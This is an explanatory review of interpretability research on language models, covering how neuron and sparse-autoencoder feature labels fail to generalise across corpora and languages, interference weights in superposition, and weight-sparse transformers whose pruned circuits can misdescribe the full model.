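| Sentences shown | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

So the annotators were not simply imagining most of the patterns. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is weak evidence that a particular neuron has a special role. The sample is small, with five to eight sets of neuron sentences per corpus, and Bolukbasi and colleagues checked earlier layers only informally.

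### Why each corpus gives its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from BERT's vector which corpus a sentence came from, so the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of the vector space.

The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The researchers measured how closely the similarities among a direction's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The match averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not.

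The third cause is annotator error. Some annotators found a pattern in just over half of the sets they judged, while one reported 1.6 patterns per set.

The first two causes are easier to picture on a map where each sentence is a point and similar sentences lie close together. Suppose the Quora questions are in the south, the Wikipedia sentences are in the north, and a neuron's activation is how far east a sentence lies. The easternmost cluster happens to be questions about songs in the south and dated events in the north. The ten easternmost points in either region therefore share a clear topic, even though moving east does not generally lead to songs or to events.

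Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction from anywhere on the map.
- A dataset-level concept becomes more common in that direction only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster, but there is no direction in which it becomes steadily more common.

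On the imaginary map, songs are a local concept. A label such as "responds to song titles" can be right on every dataset only if the concept is global, but the top ten sentences from one corpus look the same in all three cases.

### Below the strongest activations

A neuron's top ten sentences are about 0.006% of the Quora corpus, and they are not typical of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. Annotators who thought they were learning about different neurons were sometimes reading the same odd sentences again. The illusion remained after the researchers left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of questions, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

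The sentences that most activate a neuron can also hide a concept it represents. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may have something else in common. If a direction combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one example of each and appear to have no pattern.

Sampling the whole range of activations avoids some of these problems. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five equal groups, from a neuron's lowest activations to its highest, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If a token's frequency rises or falls steadily through all five groups, the neuron probably has some general relation to it. A steady rise or fall would occur 1.7% of the time if the groups were ordered randomly.

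Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs passed this test, but only 1.9% passed in all four corpora. That is still far more than would pass four times by chance, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. Yet most of the steady relations found in one corpus did not hold in the others, and some reversed. In the novels and the Wikipedia passages, 7.4% of pairs passed in both, but only 5.9% moved in the same direction, which implies that about a fifth of the shared relations had opposite signs.

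Examples in the middle of a unit's activation range can also reveal mistakes that those at the top do not. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found this in a model with a known bias, meaning that the model relied on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. The middle range may also contain more counterexamples, where the usual association does not hold, and retraining the model's last layer on such examples improved its results for the groups on which it had performed poorly.

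### Neurons tied to one token

Some neurons may keep their meaning better than those in the BERT study. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models. Such a neuron's outgoing weights line up closely with one token's vector, so the neuron raises that token's logit when active. Neo and colleagues found these neurons by scoring outgoing weights against the vocabulary, as Dar and colleagues did, so the part of the label that names the promoted token does not depend on a corpus.

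Different attention heads can activate the same neuron in different contexts. In GPT-2, one attention head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" receives input from one head in rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and from another in phrases like "account number". It has the same effect on the output in both cases, but a label describing when it is active would need to cover both.

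Neo and colleagues also took their examples from the Pile, which combines smaller datasets of code, books, academic writing and other text. For each neuron, they selected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They counted the source datasets for 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head. The prompts came from at least two datasets for all 50 pairs, and from at least three for 46 of them. A pattern that appears in several datasets is less likely to be an accident of one, which is a reason to expect labels to be more stable across datasets. But Neo and colleagues did not test each neuron separately on each dataset, and they looked only at strong activations.

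Mixing corpora is also of limited help to someone who looks only at the examples that activate a neuron most. In the BERT study, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a top ten drawn from both corpora together would have come entirely from one. Taking the same number of examples from each corpus would prevent this.

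### Plausible labels in random networks

Much of the recent work on labels concerns sparse autoencoders, whose features are often easier to label than neurons. But an autoencoder learns its features from activations on some body of text, and a language model then usually labels them from text examples, so both the features and their labels depend on data.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether good labels show that a network has learned something. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the labels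 scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

A feature in a random network can respond reliably to one word, because the weights are fixed and the word always enters the network as the same vector. A label such as "the word 'river'" can therefore be correct. In a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. Heap and colleagues also found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. They claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found what training adds, not that autoencoders miss it. A label for a single word might hold on every corpus, so success on new data would not show that the feature came from training either.

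The usual scoring method makes such labels look better than they are. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. If a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, the simpler label "the word 'bank'" will still score well, because few randomly chosen inactive texts contain the word. A harder test uses inactive texts that resemble the active ones, such as texts that activate a similar feature.

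Keeping some of an autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values also makes surprisingly little difference to how well its labels score. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders this way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In a separate experiment, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Which features an autoencoder finds therefore depends heavily on what is common in its training data.

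### Features on unfamiliar data

A feature in Gemma-2-9B that detects the phrase "living room" in English works much less well in French. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by measuring AUC, the chance that a text with the phrase activates the feature more than a text without it. The AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations, where guessing would give 0.5. The feature was completely inactive on the French phrase for "living room". Its label, which mentioned living rooms, was accurate for English but did not indicate this limit.

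Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested the effect of language more systematically with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. The table shows how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

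| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The order of the rows matches how common each kind of text probably is in the training data, but Karne did not show that this is the cause. The selection of features favours English and Russian, since every feature had to be active in both. That bias can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, which is the strongest result. But an inactive feature does not prove that the model failed to represent the meaning, because a related feature may have been active instead.

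An autoencoder may also fail on new combinations of familiar features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small example with three features in superposition. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. An autoencoder trained on this data fails on the missing pair. Similarly, a network that had stored its dog and car features together could make errors on photographs of dogs in cars.

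Features can also activate on text that does not match their labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that they represent reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens each feature responds to most into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote other non-reasoning texts that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test, though the criteria were strict. The insertions alone show that many of these features respond to words that are common in reasoning.

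When a label fails on new data, the model may still have another feature that fits. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. On SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, the best features were right about 80% of the time. Several also worked well on equations, where the question is unanswerable if a variable has no value, but they did badly on yes/no questions. Other features did work on the yes/no questions, but the search on SQuAD had missed them. Combining more of the features found on SQuAD did not help on the other datasets.

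Real changes in meaning are also hard to tell from noise in the scoring. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model label and score about 250 features in each of two models, using four corpora: the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. On one common measure, the smaller model's average score was nearly the same on every corpus, between 0.655 and 0.688, but the scores of individual features agreed poorly. Lasting differences between features accounted for between 2% and 41% of the variation, depending on the model and the measure.

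Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the datasets, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample from the same corpus, where the features' meanings could not have changed. A researcher who sees a label's score fall on new data therefore needs to know how much that score varies between samples of the old data.

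## Does a large weight between two features show a real mechanism?

A virtual weight could be useless to the model even if the labels of the two features it connects were right on every dataset. Features share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, so the connections a model needs create others as a side effect. An interference weight is a virtual weight that arises this way and is useless or harmful to the model.

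### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to copy three features from one layer to a later one through a residual stream with two dimensions. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. This is impossible because only two directions in a plane can be at right angles. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle:

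u₁ = (1, 0)

u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the later layer reads each feature along the direction in which the earlier layer wrote it, the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their directions. The weight from each feature to its own copy is 1. The weight between features 1 and 2 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the weight between features 2 and 3 is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The model therefore has six unneeded weights of −0.5 alongside the three it needs.

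Those six weights are often harmless. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values to zero. But when features 1 and 2 are both active, each of their copies receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, features 1 and 2 are both active on one input in 10,000, so the error does little harm. On data where they always occurred together, the same weights would always halve both.

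Unwanted weights can also be positive. Five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31. A model can use a small negative bias to keep this overlap from activating the wrong feature, at least when only one feature is active.

### One useful connection and eight others

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah describes what he calls weight superposition. If two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too.

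Suppose that both layers use the triangle and the model needs only one connection, a weight of 1 from feature 1 in the earlier layer to feature 1 in the later one. The simplest matrix that provides it is u₁u₁ᵀ. The virtual weight from feature i to feature j is then (uⱼ · u₁)(u₁ · uᵢ), which gives nine weights:

| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
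| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Feature 2 now excites feature 3 in the next layer, although the task did not require this connection. If the labels were "rivers" and "tax law", a reader might invent a reason for it.

Connecting the layers with a different matrix would not solve the problem. The three directions add up to zero, so their virtual weights into any later feature must also add up to zero. If the weight from feature 1 is 1, the weights from features 2 and 3 must total −1.

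### A toy model with a known answer

In a small artificial task, researchers can check which weights a network needs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The task needs only 100 of the network's 10,000 virtual weights, those that connect each feature to itself. The others are interference weights. When they retrained the network from a different random start, the needed weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

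A researcher can't always remove interference by ignoring small weights, because interference weights and useful weights can overlap in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly found this overlap when they tested a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of required connections between the features. They had already seen a similar overlap in a real language model, in the connections from a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text.

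Olah, Turner and Conerly considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight's actual and ideal values. The second depends on how removing the weight changes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, while under the second the whole weight is useful if removing it raises the loss. Only the effect on the loss can be measured without knowing the ideal weights, but measuring it separately for every pair of features takes too much computation in a large model. They describe all these results as preliminary.

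### Global weights in circuit tracing

Olah, Turner and Conerly write that avoiding interference was their main motivation for attribution graphs, the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues used in 2025 to trace a model's computation on one prompt. These graphs show only features that are active on the prompt, so they never include a large weight between two features that are never active together.

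Ameisen and colleagues also wanted global weights that describe the connections between features across all prompts. Raw virtual weights were a poor guide to these connections. For one feature that leads a model to name a game, many of the largest virtual weights came from features with no clear relation to games. Even among the largest positive weights in the model, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the features might be active together in rarer text.

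Their solution was to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features and Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight between them, the adjusted weight is

Vᵢⱼ × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ).

Suppose a later feature has a virtual weight of 5 from feature A and 0.5 from feature B. In one corpus, A is never active when the later feature is, while B has an activation of 2 whenever the later feature is active. The adjusted weights are 5 × 0 = 0 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so B now ranks above A. In another corpus, A might have an activation of 1 whenever the later feature is active. Its adjusted weight would then be 5, and A would rank first again.

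After this adjustment, more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But *Circuit Insights* notes that the adjusted weights often differ greatly from the raw ones, which makes the method sensitive to the choice of dataset. Some tiny virtual weights end up among the strongest only because the features they connect are often active together. The method also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection has a real effect.

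Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they narrowed the question to two-digit addition. They kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the virtual weights between these features were then interpretable. The result describes how the model adds, but it is little evidence of what the same features do in other contexts.

### A small transformer with 331 million virtual weights

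In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for interference weights in a trained transformer and measured how those weights affect its loss. They trained the one-layer model, which has about 2.9 million parameters, on English text and code. It has no normalisation layers, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction.

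They then calculated a separate virtual weight for every pair of parts that can affect each other directly or through an attention head. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and the outputs are 4,096 logits:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits, directly | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features, directly | 21 million |
| Features | Logits | 17 million |
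| Tokens and positions | Logits, through the four attention heads | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features, through the four attention heads | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions, in pairs | Attention scores of the four heads | 105 million |

The connections total about 331 million, more than a hundred times the original number of parameters. They all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so most cannot be set independently. The direct connections from tokens to logits are especially useful for studying interference. The labels at both ends are certain, so a badly chosen feature can't be the reason one of these weights makes no sense.

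### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the data of Varₚ(a).

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, with each token counted in proportion to the probability p that the model gives it. A weight that added the same amount to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and its variance would be zero. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit, it becomes

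effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p).

A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it increases the loss on average. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. An increase of 0.01 nats means this probability falls by about 1%. If removing a weight lowers the loss, the weight has negative helpfulness and is harmful.

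For example, suppose a token has a direct weight of 2 to a continuation that never occurs and to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. It also has a weight of 1 to a continuation that occurs 30% of the time and has a probability of 0.3. Whenever the token appears, the averages are:

| | Weight of 2, impossible continuation | Weight of 1, common continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.002 | 0.105 |
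| Helpfulness | −0.0009 | +0.09 |

The smaller weight is about 50 times as effective. The larger one has little effect because other parts of the model have already made its continuation very unlikely. Both measures use the weight multiplied by the source's activation, so rescaling a feature doesn't change them, though it can change how virtual weights rank by size.

Calculating effectiveness for every weight at once takes fairly little compute, and Turner and colleagues did so over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is much harder to estimate, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the two effects nearly cancel. For most of their helpfulness results, they used samples of weights and a billion tokens.

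### What the largest weights do

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit raises "utions" instead. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the predictions, it takes probability away from the correct token. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

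Large weights can also be informative. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text raise the Chinese full stop and the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights lower tokens such as "European". Ranking these weights by effectiveness changes little.

Ranking by effectiveness does not always move harmful weights away from the top of the list. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but other harmful weights remain near the top, mixed with helpful ones.

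A large weight can also be misleading if another path cancels it. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to where a token is. The same positions also affect the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. Together, the two effects contribute a nearly constant amount, at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The most effective weights show more of the mechanism. The main input comes through attention when the earlier text contains code such as "public" or ");". Spaces receive this input too, but strong negative weights from the space tokens keep the feature inactive there. Someone who looked only at the largest positive weights would miss this inhibition, which is an important part of how the feature works.

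To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a weight matters to the model, but a large size alone is not.

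### How many weights can be removed?

Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for the ranking:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But even after removing 85%, about 17 times as many weights remain as the original model has parameters. Cutting the number of weights to roughly the original model's parameter count made the predictions much worse.

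Removing only the weights that don't help would still leave a long list. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Some estimates were too uncertain to show whether the weight helped or hurt, but tens of percent of the weights were clearly helpful. That amounts to tens of millions of weights in the whole model, which has only one layer.

This count treats all weights equally, though their effects differ greatly. The top 2.43% of the sampled weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample. That share of the whole model would be about 8 million weights, less than three times the number of original parameters. Reaching 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million. A rough description therefore needs far fewer weights, though these estimates don't account for how removing many weights together changes their effects.

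### The choice of features

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better measure than effectiveness would help much, because many individual weights are useful however they are ranked. Helpfulness directly measures each weight's effect on the loss, and by that measure tens of percent of the weights are useful. Removing the least effective weights first leaves a similar share in place before the loss gets worse.

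Turner and colleagues suspect the problem is the choice of tokens and transcoder features as the parts to connect. For example, suppose that each of 1,000 French tokens makes each of the same 1,000 French tokens more likely to come next. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With a feature for "French" in between, it takes 1,000 weights into the feature and 1,000 out of it. Both versions compute the same function, but a person could read the second. Turner and colleagues suggest that languages or parts of speech might simplify their model in this way. They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too.

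Their argument is a convincing reason not to expect much from better rankings. It doesn't show that a much simpler description exists, because they have not found one.

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tried to get simpler connections by learning the features together with a mask that sets most virtual weights to zero, so that each feature depends on a limited number of earlier ones. In a six-layer model, Pythia-70M, many of the features and connections appeared interpretable, but features still had around 100 connections each in the version Drori examined. The features also reproduced the model's activations poorly, and many never became active. Drori considers the results too ambiguous to settle whether the approach works. The choice of features is again one of the difficulties. If a transcoder has learned separate features for "elephant", "lizard" and "cat"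 but none for "animal", a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection from each of them. Other researchers have trained the language model itself to have mostly zero weights.

### The data behind the ranking

The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" is a product of fixed matrices, so anyone can calculate it without any text. Recognizing it as interference requires knowing what follows "IN", which depends on the corpus.

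A small change in the corpus can turn a harmful weight into a helpful one. In the example with a weight of 2 and a probability of 0.001, the weight adds about 0.0009 nats to the model's loss each time the continuation fails to occur, and reduces the loss by almost 2 nats when it does occur. The weight would therefore help on average if the continuation followed the token once in 2,000 times. Text with careless capitals, in which "DIMINutions" sometimes appeared, might make the weight between "IN" and "utions" helpful.

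Other ways of choosing the important connections also need data. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's matrices into simpler components and scores the connection between two of them as a dot product multiplied by an average over a corpus. WeightLens, the *Circuit Insights* method that needs no corpus, still has to run the network on its candidate tokens.

Interference weights can also matter on inputs unlike any in the corpus. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can construct inputs that activate features in combinations never found in natural data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives evidence from toy models and the image classifier ResNet18 that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. Olah, Turner and Conerly think researchers can probably ignore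 interference weights when studying whether a model's aims are safe, but they are not fully convinced. Researchers studying how an attacker could fool the model would need to account for them.

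## Can one description of a weight hold on all the text a model reads?

If ablating a weight makes a language model's predictions worse, the weight is useful on at least some text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for a short rule describing the text on which each weight matters.

### Writing and scoring a rule

After ablating a weight, the researchers keep the positions in the text that account for 90% of the total change in the model's predictions. A language model receives these positions with eight tokens of context on either side and writes a rule as a short Python function, which returns true or false for each position in a text. For example, the rule for one weight in a model of computer code returns true wherever the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers collect 100 candidate rules for each weight and keep the one with the best score.

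The score depends on four measurements of the model's loss:

- L₀ is the loss of the unmodified model.
- L_all is the loss with the weight ablated everywhere.
- L_true is the loss with the weight ablated everywhere except where the rule is true.
- L_false is the loss with the weight ablated everywhere except where the rule is false.

From these they calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L_all − L₀)

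inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀) / (L_all − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 with the weight ablated everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the rule is true gives 2.001, so the recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the rule is false gives 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of the positions. The second condition excludes rules that are always true, which would get a perfect score because they keep the weight everywhere. A rule true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5. Weights with almost no effect on the loss can still pass by chance, because dividing by a tiny difference makes their scores very noisy.

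### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four small models. Two are weight-sparse, meaning training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. The other two are ordinary dense models, one of which has the same design and training text as one of the sparse models. For the strictest test, the researchers scored each rule on ten fresh slices of text and counted a weight only if its average score was at least 0.75 and clearly above what noise could produce.

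| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh slice | Ten fresh slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, about one in eight of Pythia's weights seemed to have a good description, but almost none of these descriptions held on other text. When the researchers changed the slice of text, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with only 47% in Pythia.

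The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12% to 31%, for the share of a sparse model's weights that have a single short description. That range doesn't match any column of the table. The nearest figure is in the introduction, which gives rates of up to 20% to 30% among weights with a large effect on the loss. The relevant rates for a nonzero weight picked at random are 15.0% and 9.6%.

Switching to a different language model to write the rules changed these rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule about nearby tokens can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may have a simple meaning that the method can't find. Even a rule that passes only describes when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes.

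The fresh slices all came from the same distribution as the original text. The code model's loss rose from 2.34 on Python to 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured this to check that Python was a good match for the training data. They left the question of whether the rules still hold on different text to later work. The "import" or "from" rule, for example, might not hold on English prose. "From" is common there, so the rule would often be true, but the weight might have no useful effect outside an import statement.

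### A rule that has to look back

Some weights can be described clearly only by rules that use earlier tokens. One weight in the code model lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The same mark can open or close a string, so the current token alone doesn't show whether the weight matters. When rules could use only that token, the best one scored −0.98, far worse than a random choice of positions, and the weight would have counted as uninterpretable. When rules could also use the eight previous tokens, the best one scored 0.83. Many strings are longer than eight tokens, so other weights of this kind could still seem uninterpretable.

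Describing weights separately can also reveal more than a neuron's label does. One neuron in the sparse story model is most active on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six positive weights matter on verbs of speech, and three negative ones matter on words such as "thought" and "believed", which occur in similar places. Seven others matter at commas and full stops. Not every rule in this group passed, as the one for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of its weight's effect.

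### Training a model with few weights

The sparse code model comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python with most weights fixed at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many units. A post about this work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls it a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights.

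To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest set of nodes that could do it while every other node was frozen at its average activation. A node here is a single neuron or a single entry in one of the vectors that the model's parts read and write. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

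The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training distribution and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning.

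Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages a signal for "[" over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a list within a list. From this interpretation, Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of error. An unmatched "[" in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with "]]", and a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with "]". Both predictions were correct, and the second held in the full model as well as the pruned one. These results support the interpretation better than a good score on the original task would, because the predictions concerned new kinds of input.

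Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but they have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. Changing a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the dense model chose, but this work is at an early stage.

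### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But Drori found several signs that the circuits did not match what the full models were doing.

One test used a nonsensical task. After a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but 30 is still few for a task the model had no reason to learn.

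In the circuit for "he" and "she", the attention head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, while in the full model the same head attends mainly to the name. The circuit still works because its other nodes are almost inactive on every word except the name. It therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name. Some nodes also change roles. In a related task, one node's activation at the end of the prompt shows the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but not in the full model.

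That task used prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so the pronoun could be predicted either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Drori then tried prompts in which both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss on the original prompts. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender prompts. A perfect description of one of these circuits could therefore be wrong about the full model.

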